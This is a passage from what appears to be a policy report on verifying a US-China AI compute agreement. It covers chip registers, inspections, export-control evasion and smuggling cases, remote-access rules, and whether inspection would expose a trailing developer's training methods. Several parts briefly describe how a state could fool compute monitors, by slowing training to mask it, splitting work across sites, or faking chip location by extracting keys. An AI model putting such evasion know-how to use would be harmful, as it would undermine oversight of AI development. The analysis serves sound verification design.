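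Baker and colleagues propose monitoring only for much larger activities, which would take thousands of chips several months. If a violation meant using 5,000 chips for three months, it would take an eighth of the chip time that a data centre with 10,000 chips has in a year, so the operator could leave far more of that time unexplained. A state could cheat by spreading the work over several sites, so monitors would have to add up the unexplained time at all of them. Even so, the looser limit would let a state keep many more of its activities private. Limits on nuclear weapons likewise need closer monitoring when they are lower.

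The ceiling may also have to fall, because the number of calculations needed to train a model of a given ability drops about threefold each year, according to research cited by Scher and colleagues. After two years, a limit meant to catch the same ability would have to be about nine times lower. Monitors would then need to look at smaller clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of an agreement to fail. A state that accepted light monitoring at first might face demands for much more within a few years. The draft treaty restricts research into more efficient training partly to prevent this.

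### What each kind of monitoring gives away

| Kind of monitoring | What it can prove | What else it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | The declared chips exist and are at the declared sites | Total compute, the types of chip, and the addresses of data centres |
| Site visits | Nobody has added, removed or altered chips | Security, power supply, and military or intelligence work in the same building |
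| Inspections of chip factories | New chips go to declared data centres | Output, the share of chips that fail, and the factory's equipment |
| Training records | A training run stayed within the limit and used permitted methods | Code, data and the model itself |
| Power and network data | The chips' activity fits the declared work | The timing of experiments, breakdowns and spare capacity |
| Model tests | A model lacks a forbidden ability | Its strengths and weaknesses |

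Baker and colleagues consider declarations of ownership less sensitive than declarations of use, because model weights and algorithms are directly valuable to a competitor and a list of data centres is not. They accept that an enemy could use the list to choose targets, but point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. That ranking may suit a leading company better than a trailing state. China's best models may be only months behind, but a chip count would reveal where it is weakest.

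Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate data centres with as few as about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and Koopmanschap and Barten give about the same size as the point below which satellites might miss them. A register limited to data centres above that size would mostly confirm what Washington already knew. One that included sites with as few as 16 chips would reveal hundreds or thousands of smaller sites, if China has that many, which the government could otherwise hope to keep secret.

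Inspectors could start site visits almost at once. Scher and Thiergart also discuss chips that would report their location by measuring how quickly they exchange signals with servers around the world. Such a chip might reveal only its general area, but they think the method would take at least two years to secure, and the owner could fake a location by extracting the chip's secret digital key.

Training records are the most sensitive. Scher and Thiergart warn that in some futures a government might guard its AI code as closely as the locations of its nuclear weapons. One remedy is to re-run part of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust and disclose only whether the declaration was accurate. It is a separate question whether seeing the code would help the stronger side copy a trailing developer's more efficient methods.

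Power data is less intrusive to collect, but it is also weaker evidence. Scher and Thiergart say that a state could probably disguise training by, for example, running it 20% more slowly so that the chips seemed to be running a finished model. The readings would be more useful if an inspector examined the code for a permitted task once, recorded the task's normal power use, and then watched for departures. The inspector would then not need continuous access to the code.

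They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. Training a large model requires many chips to exchange data quickly, while running a finished one requires much less traffic. Inspectors could rule out most large training runs without seeing any code by checking that groups of about 128 chips had only slow links to the outside. This limit might also make some permitted work, such as generating video, impractical.

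Model tests would probably expose the leader more than the trailing power. Anyone can already test an open-weight model, whose developer has published its weights, so an official test would reveal little more. A leading developer's unreleased model is a more valuable secret.

### Could monitors learn only what they need?

Daley extends demonstrable control from single devices to the whole monitoring system, and calls the result filterability. The system itself should separate proof of compliance from everything else, rather than rely on inspectors' promises to ignore what they see. It should also let the inspected state check what the monitors kept and passed on.

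Deciding what to disclose is difficult because a rival could piece together small facts. Daley points out that a series of simple reports on chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that patterns of breakdowns could show how reliable a country's computing is. An intelligence service could combine this information with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers. It could also store the reports and analyse them years later with better AI, so the disclosing state would have to guess what its rival might work out in the future.

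Daley fears a vicious circle. A state worried about spying reports less, which leaves its rival less sure that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival state then use the doubt to demand more access, which makes the first state worry more about spying. His example is the 1963 nuclear test ban negotiations, when Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Each number was a political judgement about how much doubt to accept. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the ones that needed inspection.

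Daley cites recent work on minimal disclosure that demonstrated a way to measure and reduce the information leaked in six narrowly defined verification tasks. He considers the method useful but does not take it as evidence that a whole monitoring system could keep secrets from a determined state. Passing six separate tests would not show what a rival could learn by combining their results with other intelligence.

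*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would tap the data moving through a cluster of AI chips and record a fingerprint of it, a short code that anyone holding the same data can reproduce. An inspector could later confirm that declared data matched the fingerprint without having kept the data itself. The proposal is a schematic design, and the operator would still have to show the data to something both sides trusted when it was checked.

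Secure hardware might do that job. Some chips already have a feature called Confidential Computing, which is meant to let two parties run an agreed program on data that neither can read. Baker and colleagues report that the UK government's AI Security Institute has used a version of it to run confidential safety tests with the American developer Anthropic, but they expect that skilled attackers could break current versions.

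Hardware would be a particular problem for a country that relied on its rival's chips. Baker and colleagues explain that the company that makes a chip usually decides which basic software the chip will accept, so Chinese officials using American chips would have to trust that the manufacturer had left no hidden way in. Huawei has announced its own version of Confidential Computing, which American inspectors would have similar reasons to doubt. Baker and colleagues think it may be possible to transfer control of the software to a chosen verifier, but the two governments would still have to agree on one.

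Whistleblower schemes and staff interviews need little preparation, and human inspectors could visit declared sites now, but the technical methods that would filter out secrets need years of development. Scher and Thiergart suggest substituting greater access until then, so an agreement signed soon would reveal more than one signed later. A trailing power that feared exposure might reasonably prefer to develop those methods first, but the delay would give developers time to make training cheaper and harder to monitor.

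### Who has reason to go first?

The trailing power may have more to gain from mutual monitoring than the leader. Daley imagines an agreement in which the United States and China would give notice of large training runs without having to limit them. Both might want the warning if a lead in AI brought only a brief advantage. But if a large enough lead could become permanent, the warning would weaken the leader's position. Daley thinks the leader would then have no incentive to take part, while the side that expected to fall behind might welcome the arrangement.

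This complicates the idea that inspection always harms the weaker side more. China would reveal its shortage of chips, but it would also learn when an American company was about to train a much more powerful model. In 1955 Khrushchev refused a similar exchange, even though warning of an American attack would have been valuable to him. The value of a warning depends on whether the weaker side can act on it. China could respond by starting its own training run, if it had enough chips, or by trying to stop the American one through diplomacy or threats.

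A schedule in the draft treaty's commentary would have the leader disclose earlier, though it doesn't name the leader. Scher and colleagues suggest that countries could declare data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days, those with more than 10,000 in the next thirty, and smaller ones later, because intelligence services would need time to get better at finding small sites. A country with many more chips would probably have more of the largest data centres, so the United States would make most of the early declarations. China could see whether Washington had been honest before it had to reveal its own smaller clusters.

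The early duty would require China to give up little, since the largest data centres are the hardest to hide, and Scher and colleagues warn that the delay would give states more chances to conceal chips. The finished treaty would require the United States to pause its largest training runs, but unless the limits began at the same time as the early duty, American companies could keep training while China disclosed its data centres. The United States would make a larger concession if it began that pause, or relaxed its controls on chip sales, before the Chinese register was due.

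## Would declaring chips reveal how export controls had been evaded?

American officials would compare a Chinese chip register with their own records of licensed sales and ask about any difference. The draft AI treaties use such a register to enforce limits on future training, but for a country under export controls, it is also a record of past purchases.

Suppose China declared 1,000,000 AI chips. Washington licensed 600,000 of them and estimates that Chinese factories made another 250,000, which leaves 150,000 unexplained.

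If 150,000 chips were unexplained, that would not prove that smugglers supplied them. Sellers needed no licence for many chips before the United States tightened its rules in October 2022 and again a year later. Washington would also have only an estimate of Chinese production. If that estimate were wrong by up to 100,000 chips in either direction, the unexplained number could be anywhere from 50,000 to 250,000.

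Serial numbers and purchase dates would give investigators leads to follow when a total looked suspicious. Nvidia and the companies that build its chips into servers can trace a serial number to the first buyer, perhaps a distributor in Southeast Asia. The distributor's invoices might then lead to an intermediary, and the intermediary's to a Chinese customer. If the distributor had told its American supplier that the chips would stay in its own data centre, investigators would also have evidence of a false statement. American prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges for export offences, so a register compiled in 2027 could expose people to prosecution for purchases made as far back as 2022.

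China could leave the 150,000 chips off the register so that its total matched American records, but if an inspector found them, China would be caught breaking the new agreement. Iraq faced a similar choice in the 1990s, when admitting past deception made its position worse. China's position would differ because it never promised to obey American export controls and does not accept them as legitimate. An admission would mainly damage its chip supply, since the sellers could go to prison and the remaining routes could close.

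### What the estimates and court cases establish

Nobody outside China knows how many controlled chips have reached the country. One way to estimate the number is to count chips worldwide and look for those without a known owner. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million chips to China, and that another 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. If China declared far more than 1.12 million, analysts would know that some of the unknown owners were Chinese, although some of the additional chips could be lawful purchases that Epoch had missed.

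In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because researchers have to extrapolate from the evidence that surfaces. The *Financial Times* examined sales contracts and company filings and reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's controlled chips had reached China in three months. That would be about 32,000 chips at $31,000 each, roughly the price of an H100 that year. Nvidia replied that building data centres from smuggled products made no technical or economic sense, because the company supports only authorised ones.

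American courts have confirmed much less. In October 2025 a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports. Prosecutors said the two had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. That is about 5,000 chips at the same price, a small fraction of the middle estimate for 2024.

Other cases began with charges, which are only allegations. In August 2025 US prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals in California with shipping advanced chips to China without licences. That November they charged four people over chips that had allegedly reached China through Malaysia and Thailand. In March 2026 they charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer and two other people linked to the company, but not the company itself, over servers allegedly diverted to China.

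Whether a sale was lawful can depend on its date. In December 2025, on the day the Justice Department announced the Texas guilty pleas, President Donald Trump said he would allow licensed sales of the H200 to China. A register that listed H200s without dates could not distinguish smuggled chips from later lawful purchases.

Some accusations have not led to charges. In June 2025 an unnamed senior American official told Reuters that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to evade the controls. Nvidia said its own review indicated that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market.

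The most prominent current case is Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore and a large Nvidia customer. Hardwareluxx's *Jensen Huang vor dem US-Kongress* distinguishes two suspicions: that restricted chips went to China, and that the company rented computing power located outside China to Chinese customers. In November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its Entity List, along with a Malaysian subsidiary and a unit of the Chinese company Alibaba that had a financing agreement with the subsidiary. Anyone sending US-controlled goods to a listed company needs a licence, which the department usually refuses. Listing is an administrative decision that does not require proof of a crime.

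Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang vows to ‘get to the bottom’ of chip diversion*. Commerce Department investigators began examining the company in 2024, but no charges or court filings were public as of 1 December 2026, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

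On that day Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, answered questions from two House committees in private. He said that Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China "to the best of my knowledge". Gregory Meeks, a senior Democrat, said afterwards that Huang had admitted under oath that some Nvidia chips had gone to China. The Republican majority said only that Huang had not disputed reports of smuggling. In prepared remarks for a Senate hearing two days later, Huang said that he wanted to "get to the bottom of this". *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) describes his defence as being that Nvidia did not know. A Chinese register with serial numbers would help to test that defence, so the register could also harm American companies.

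### Chips that never entered China

Chinese companies could also use the most advanced chips by renting time on them in other countries. Since October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, had barred exports of such chips "for an entity" headquartered in China. But the rule did not specify whether this covered exports to a Malaysian data centre with Chinese customers, and BIS had advised that its regulations did not cover selling computing capacity. Chinese companies rented chips this way, and exports of American chips to Southeast Asia grew.

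The US Bureau of Industry and Security restricted the practice in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule released on 16 November 2026 that took effect three days later. Under the rule, sellers need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if they know that it gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The same limit covers companies from Macau and 21 other countries under American arms embargoes. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), 758 H100s would exceed the limit, as would 223 of the newer B300s.

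The bureau also began requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. It exempts American-owned recipients whose suppliers send it monthly reports.

The bureau also applies part of this policy to the past. It now says the 2023 rule already required a licence if a Chinese company remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. On this reading, some rentals that looked lawful at the time were violations. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the bureau's claims about earlier deployments "contestable". WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests it doubted it already had that power. The bill has not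 become law.

Not all overseas rental is evasion, then. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole* mentions that B300 chips were found in a data centre used by China Telecom, a state-owned company. If the chips were in China, they got there unlawfully, because the H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese buyers can license. If they were abroad, whether this was evasion would depend on how much of the data centre the company used and on whether the bureau is right about 2023.

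China's declaration would include chips rented abroad only if an agreement counted chips by user rather than by location. China would then have to name foreign data centres that the bureau might accuse of past violations. Malaysia may supply part of this information anyway. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

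The American rule also treats a failure to disclose as evidence. If a data centre will not or cannot show who its customers are, the bureau presumes that a seller who supplies it anyway knows of a violation. This puts the unravelling argument into law, but an operator could have an innocent reason for refusing, such as a promise to keep its customers' names confidential.

Chinese officials objected the next day. The foreign ministry called the restrictions economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry accused Washington of interfering in "normal trade and cooperation" and threatened countermeasures if it persisted. If the rentals were normal trade, Chinese companies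 have no wrongdoing to admit, but that argument gives little protection to an operator in Malaysia that needs American chips to stay in business.

### Could the chips report where they are?

If chips reported their locations, Washington could learn much of this without a Chinese declaration. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location verification for exported advanced chips. One possible method is the signal timing that Scher and Thiergart describe.

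On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip, designed for sale in China, contained back doors, which are hidden ways to access or control a chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Nvidia said its chips had no back doors and argued publicly against building in a remote off switch. That December Reuters reported that Nvidia had developed software that could estimate where a chip was operating. Nvidia described installing it as optional for customers.

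Timing a signal to check a chip's location would not let anyone control the chip. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, had said he also wanted to stop unlicensed chips from starting up, so Beijing had some reason to fear that a location check would become a way to disable chips. Chinese users would also have to trust the manufacturer's description of the software. No public evidence shows that Nvidia's chips contain a back door.

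A government that wanted to hide smuggled chips could also object to back doors. Offering visits by human inspectors could help to show which concern was real, because a person reading a serial number cannot switch the chip off. If China accepted the visits, its concern about back doors would probably be sincere. A refusal would be harder to interpret, because inspectors collect other information too.

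Checks after delivery may be rare even for lawful sales. According to Hardwareluxx, Meeks reported that Nvidia's general counsel knew of none on the H200s sold to China. Nvidia had said shortly before that it would continue such checks on site.

### A low count is revealing too

A declaration with no smuggled chips in it would still help Washington to judge its export controls. The table varies the earlier example.

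| Declared total | Licensed imports | Made at home | Unexplained | What Washington might conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700,000 | 600,000 | 100,000 | 0 | The controls work, and China cannot replace the missing chips |
| 1,000,000 | 600,000 | 250,000 | 150,000 | The controls leak |
| 1,000,000 | 600,000 | 400,000 | 0 | Smuggling is not the problem, because China is making its own chips |

If a declaration showed how badly China needed American chips, Washington would have a good reason to keep the controls and to ask for more in return for relaxing them. A uranium survey would have exposed a similar weakness by showing how poor Soviet ore was.

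The third case is harder to predict. American officials might decide that withholding chips was pointless and sell more of them, or they might tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. China would have reason to exaggerate its output if it expected more sales, and to understate it if it expected tighter equipment controls.

Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that China had ordered few H200s while it tried to build its own chips, and that it was "probably many years behind" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A declared count of China's home-made chips would test his opinion. A low count, combined with few orders, would also suggest that Beijing was accepting a shortage to reduce its dependence on American suppliers.

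Declaring a chip as Chinese-made could also conceal a purchase abroad. In 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart an AI processor from the Chinese company Huawei and found a component made by TSMC, which American rules barred from supplying Huawei. TSMC had stopped shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the component. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. If a Chinese register listed such processors as domestic, it would overstate what Chinese factories could do, and an inspector who opened one might discover the foreign supplier. The November 2026 rule also narrows the ways a foreign factory can treat chips designed by Chinese companies as uncontrolled.

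### Ways to make a declaration safer

Neither government has publicly offered an amnesty for past purchases. The closest thing is the American bureau's advice that companies that broke the 2023 rule should disclose it voluntarily, which can reduce a penalty but does not guarantee immunity. A full amnesty would protect the people named in a register from American prosecutors, but not from other governments. Singapore, for example, charged three men with fraud in 2025 over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. Washington would also still learn which routes the chips had taken and could close them, and Congress could hold hearings, as it did with Huang.

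China could declare totals without serial numbers. The confidential reports that Scher and colleagues sketch as a step toward their treaty come close to this, since only the finished treaty would ask for serial numbers. A total would protect individual sellers but still reveal the 150,000 unexplained chips. A breakdown by type would be worse for China, because listing any B300s would show that it had obtained chips it could not license. Reporting only combined computing power would hide the types, since 758 H100s and 223 B300s provide about the same amount, but inspectors would struggle to check the figure because they could not match a particular chip to an entry.

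In 2019, Sébastien Philippe, Alexander Glaser and Edward Felten proposed a compromise for declaring North Korea's nuclear weapons. North Korea would submit a complete encrypted list at the start, which it could not change later, and reveal it piece by piece as negotiations progressed. China could do the same with the serial numbers of its chips, revealing each part only after the United States had made a concession. This would delay disclosure, but if the arrangement collapsed, the United States would still know whatever China had already revealed.

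A neutral agency could hold the register in confidence and report only whether the declaration was accurate. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested that the world might need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence, and that tracking compute and energy use could help. Scher and colleagues' technical body could not keep the register confidential, because it would have to pass everything on to both governments. A neutral agency would still need Nvidia's sales records to check the register, and if it asked about one serial number, Nvidia would learn which chip had turned up in China. The agency could avoid this by obtaining the entire sales list and matching the serial numbers itself. Its staff could still leak, and Iraq's experience with UNSCOM gives a trailing power reason to expect spies among them.

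The United States already eases some export controls, on a small scale, in exchange for disclosure. Under the November 2026 rule, a data centre that provides Chinese companies only with systems for recommending products or content needs no licence if the exporter reports the arrangement. Other data centres that already supply Chinese companies with significant computing power have until about 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, or they may face restrictions on future exports. Applying is risky because the applicant must describe its Chinese business, which the bureau may consider a past violation, before the bureau decides case by case whether to grant the licence. An operator would be safer if the licence came with immunity for what the application revealed.

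The draft treaty would set up the same exchange between countries by presuming approval for chip sales within the coalition. China's declaration would reveal how many chips it has and how much it relies on foreign ones, and Washington would keep that information even if it later withdrew the licences. The offer would also be a weak inducement if it covered only chips China was reluctant to buy, as Bessent's remark about H200 orders suggests.

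## Would inspection give away a trailing developer's more efficient methods?

A chip register shows how many chips a country has, but not how efficiently its developers use them. A developer with better methods can train an equally good model on fewer chips, so a trailing power might guard its methods more closely than its chip count. Inspection endangers those methods only if inspectors see records that reveal them and the leader does not already know what the records contain.

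### How methods make up for missing chips

Researchers usually measure algorithmic efficiency by how little compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains "effective compute", which is a developer's compute multiplied by the efficiency of its methods.

Suppose the leader has 100 units of compute and the trailing developer has 25, but the trailing developer's methods are four times as efficient. Both have 100 units of effective compute, and their models are equally good. If inspectors reveal the methods and the leader adopts them, the leader's effective compute rises to 400 units. The table also shows what would happen if an agreement had first limited both developers to 25 units of compute.

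| Situation | Trailing developer's effective compute | Leader's effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| No limit, methods secret | 25 × 4 = 100 | 100 × 1 = 100 |
| No limit, methods revealed | 25 × 4 = 100 | 100 × 4 = 400 |
| Both limited to 25, methods secret | 25 × 4 = 100 | 25 × 1 = 25 |
| Both limited to 25, methods revealed | 25 × 4 = 100 | 25 × 4 = 100 |

If inspection comes first, the trailing developer falls from level with its rival to four times behind, but if the limit comes first, it only falls from ahead to level.

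The result depends on the trailing developer having the better methods. If both sides revealed everything, they would have the same methods, and the leader would be four times ahead because it has four times the chips, whatever each had known before. A trailing developer whose methods were half as efficient as the leader's would start eight times behind, so it would gain from the exchange by ending only four times behind.

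A method may also be more or less useful to the leader than to its inventor. DeepSeek has written software to run its models well on Huawei's chips, which would be little use to a company with plenty of Nvidia chips. Other methods bring larger gains at larger scale. Epoch AI describes an experiment in which a modern model design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. If the trailing developer's fourfold gain came from a method like that, the leader could end up more than four times ahead.

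### How fast do methods improve?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found algorithmic efficiency was improving roughly two- to sixfold a year. Newer estimates vary more widely.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 tests. They compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama to estimate how much capability extra compute adds when the methods stay the same. They attributed the rest of the improvement in frontier models to better methods. Their central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year, but estimates based on each Llama generation alone were fourfold, fivefold and twentyfold.

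A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues drafted their treaty, studied how quickly the compute needed to match an existing AI capability falls. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the models that used the least compute to reach each capability level between 2023 and 2025. The estimated improvement is 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how the results are combined.

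Trends drawn through a few models can mislead. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. At that pace, developers would become more than 200 million times as efficient in a year.

The lowest recent figure comes from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), which combines one estimate of the compute needed to run models with three estimates of the compute needed to train them.

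The table gives each source's best guess. The last column shows how long the field would take to become four times as efficient at that rate.

| Source | Improvement per year | Range | Time to improve fourfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | 2.5 times | 1.5 to 7.5 | 18 months |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times | 1 to 50 | 9 months |
| Epoch AI | 10 times | 2 to 50 | 7 months |
| MIRI | 20 times | 2 to 200 | 6 months |

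A trailing developer with a fourfold efficiency advantage could therefore expect a leader improving at the average rate to catch up within 6 to 18 months, even without inspection. With inspection, it would lose that advantage sooner. On Ho and colleagues' scale, four times as much effective compute equals about five months of progress at the frontier, so the loss would set the developer back by months rather than years.

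These rates describe the whole field, so we cannot tell from them whether Chinese methods are better than American ones. Nor does China need better methods to be only months behind with about 5.5% of the world's frontier chips. A developer uses only some of its chips for any one training run, and matching a capability takes less compute than reaching it first. The leader also has an advantage in finding new methods. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports research showing that developers needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate the biggest advances.

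### Which records would give the methods away?

Inspectors would learn almost nothing about a developer's methods from its compute total. In the example, if they knew that the trailing developer had used 25 units, they could test its finished model and work out that its methods were four times as efficient. They still would not know why, but the leader would learn that a better method existed and which company to study.

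Training code and data would reveal much more, but how much an inspector would learn from each record depends on what the developer has already published. DeepSeek, for example, released its V4 models in April 2026 with a long technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

| Record | What a rival could learn | What DeepSeek published about V4 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute total | The scale of the training run | The model's size and the amount of text, from which anyone can estimate the total |
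| Architecture | How to get the same result with fewer calculations | Equations, diagrams and settings |
| Training logs | Which settings work, what went wrong and how to fix it | The main settings and two remedies for unstable training |
| Data mixture | Which sources to use, in what proportions, and how to filter them | Broad categories and some filtering methods |
| Weights | The model itself | All of them |

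By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per active parameter for each token (a word or part of one). The larger V4 model uses 49 billion of its parameters at a time and trained on 33 trillion tokens, so its main training run took roughly 10^25 calculations, ten times the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. An official declaration of the total would have added little to what DeepSeek had published.

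An agreement that started with compute totals might still lead to demands that developers disclose their methods, because a compute limit has to fall as methods improve. To decide how far to lower it, governments would need to know how efficient the best methods were, and the obvious developer to ask would be the most efficient one.

### What DeepSeek's costs showed

DeepSeek became the standard example of a Chinese company training a strong model with less computing in December 2024, when it reported that the final training run for its V3 model had used 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. At $2 an hour, the run cost $5.6 million. Meta had reported using 30.8 million chip-hours on faster chips for its largest Llama 3.1 model, and V3 matched or beat that model on most of the tests that DeepSeek published.

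Many commentators unfairly compared the $5.6 million with the entire budgets of American companies. DeepSeek had said that the figure left out its earlier research and experiments. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion. In September 2025 DeepSeek said that turning V3 into its reasoning model R1 had cost $294,000, which did not include the cost of V3.

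Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, disputed that V3 was a breakthrough in efficiency. He wrote in January 2025 that it came close to American models seven to ten months older, at about the cost he would expect given the yearly fall in training costs. If he was right, DeepSeek had no large lead in methods for inspectors to expose. He also expected American and Chinese companies to apply DeepSeek's innovations to much larger training runs. The leader does the same in the worked example, but here it would have learned the methods from a published paper. Amodei was a competitor arguing for export controls, so he had reason to play down what DeepSeek had achieved with few chips.

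Judging by V4, better methods reduced DeepSeek's need for chips without removing it. By the same rule of thumb, V4 took about three times as much compute to train as V3. The clearest savings are in running the model. With very long inputs, the larger V4 model needs 27% as many calculations per token as DeepSeek's previous model and a tenth as much of one kind of memory. DeepSeek estimates that V4 trails the best American models in reasoning by three to six months.

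ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) suggests the gap feels larger. It also relays Chinese reports of a serious training failure in mid-2025, while DeepSeek was adapting its work to new chips, and quotes the company's notice that a shortage of advanced chips limited how many V4-Pro users it could serve. An inspector with the training logs would have learned about that failure as well as the methods. IEEE ComSoc's *China's open source AI models to capture a larger share* cites an Epoch AI estimate that Chinese models trail by about seven months on average. The gap narrowed around the release of R1 in early 2025 and then widened again.

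Low prices are weaker evidence of efficiency, because a company can sell below cost to win customers, and American companies may charge far more than their models cost to run. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* lists V4-Pro at $3.48 per million output tokens, compared with $25 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and $30 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) described cheap Chinese models as a threat to American companies' sales.

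### Why Chinese developers publish their methods

Inspectors can learn fewer secrets from a developer that publishes its methods. Luong (2026) writes in *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission on China, that most Chinese AI laboratories publish their models' source code and weights. Luong argues that wide use of these models helps developers improve them, which attracts more users. By March 2026, outside developers had made more than 100,000 variations of Alibaba's Qwen models.

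Publishing also suits companies with little compute, because customers can run an open-weight model on their own machines and the developer does not have to serve them all. Kyle Miller, a Georgetown University analyst cited by IEEE ComSoc, argues that China gives up some control over its technology so that it spreads faster, which partly makes up for the difficulty of competing directly with OpenAI and Anthropic. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has given a less commercial reason, saying that China should contribute to innovation and stop relying on what others invent.

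By the spring of 2026, some companies were keeping their best models closed. South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI giants pivot toward proprietary models to drive revenue, performance* (2026) reported that Alibaba and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) had chosen not to release some new models, although no company said it was abandoning open source. It added that the most powerful models were becoming too large for most customers to run on their own hardware. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* gives a simpler explanation, that the companies need to make money. Alibaba later kept Qwen3.7-Max closed too but released the weights of some smaller models, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*.

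DeepSeek went against this trend with V4. Yicai Global's *China's AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals* reports that Chinese open models had reached 41% of worldwide downloads, passing American ones for the first time. So by the summer of 2026, Chinese developers were still publishing a great deal, but an outsider could learn much more about DeepSeek's best model than about Alibaba's.

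Inspection would still reveal open developers' methods before they published them. A company usually publishes a model's design when it releases the model, but Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would require it to show inspectors its code and data before training began. The leader might then learn a method six months earlier. At the rates in the table above, the field's methods become 1.6 to 4.5 times as efficient in six months, so an early look could be valuable even if the developer had planned to publish.

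### What they keep back

DeepSeek describes V4's training data only in general terms, such as mathematics, code, web pages and long documents. The Decoder points out that it names no particular datasets or licences. An Epoch AI essay suggests that data may be the most valuable part, because most of the measured gains in efficiency may come from better data rather than better algorithms. It gives the example of developers replacing unfiltered web text with heavily processed, often artificial text aimed at the skills they wanted. The essay leaves open whether data can explain the whole gain. But if data matters this much, inspectors who saw DeepSeek's data mixture could learn more than from another hundred pages on its architecture.

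The leader also has secrets about data. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate websites. American companies might object to Chinese inspectors reading their training data as strongly as Chinese companies would object to American inspectors.

### Did Chinese companies train on American models?

Training data could also expose distillation, which American companies have accused Chinese ones of doing. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one, which can save a lot of compute. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of the stronger model's abilities while using 3% of the compute.

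OpenAI told the *Financial Times* in January 2025 that it had found some evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, which its terms of use forbid. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. In April a White House official accused Chinese organisations of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The Chinese embassy in Washington rejected the accusation and complained of unjustified pressure on Chinese companies.

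DeepSeek was more specific in the material published with its R1 paper in September 2025, saying that it had not trained R1 on reasoning examples copied from OpenAI's models. But it acknowledged that V3 had learned from web pages, some of which contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 might have picked up some of their knowledge indirectly. The V4 report describes distillation from DeepSeek's own specialised models but, as The Decoder notes, does not confirm any from American ones.

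Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek. Even at 10,000 tokens each, they would amount to less than 0.01% of the text V4 trained on. They could still have mattered, because a small number of good examples late in training can teach a model a great deal. Nobody outside the companies knows how much distillation contributed to Chinese models, but Epoch AI says distillation cannot explain all of their catching up.

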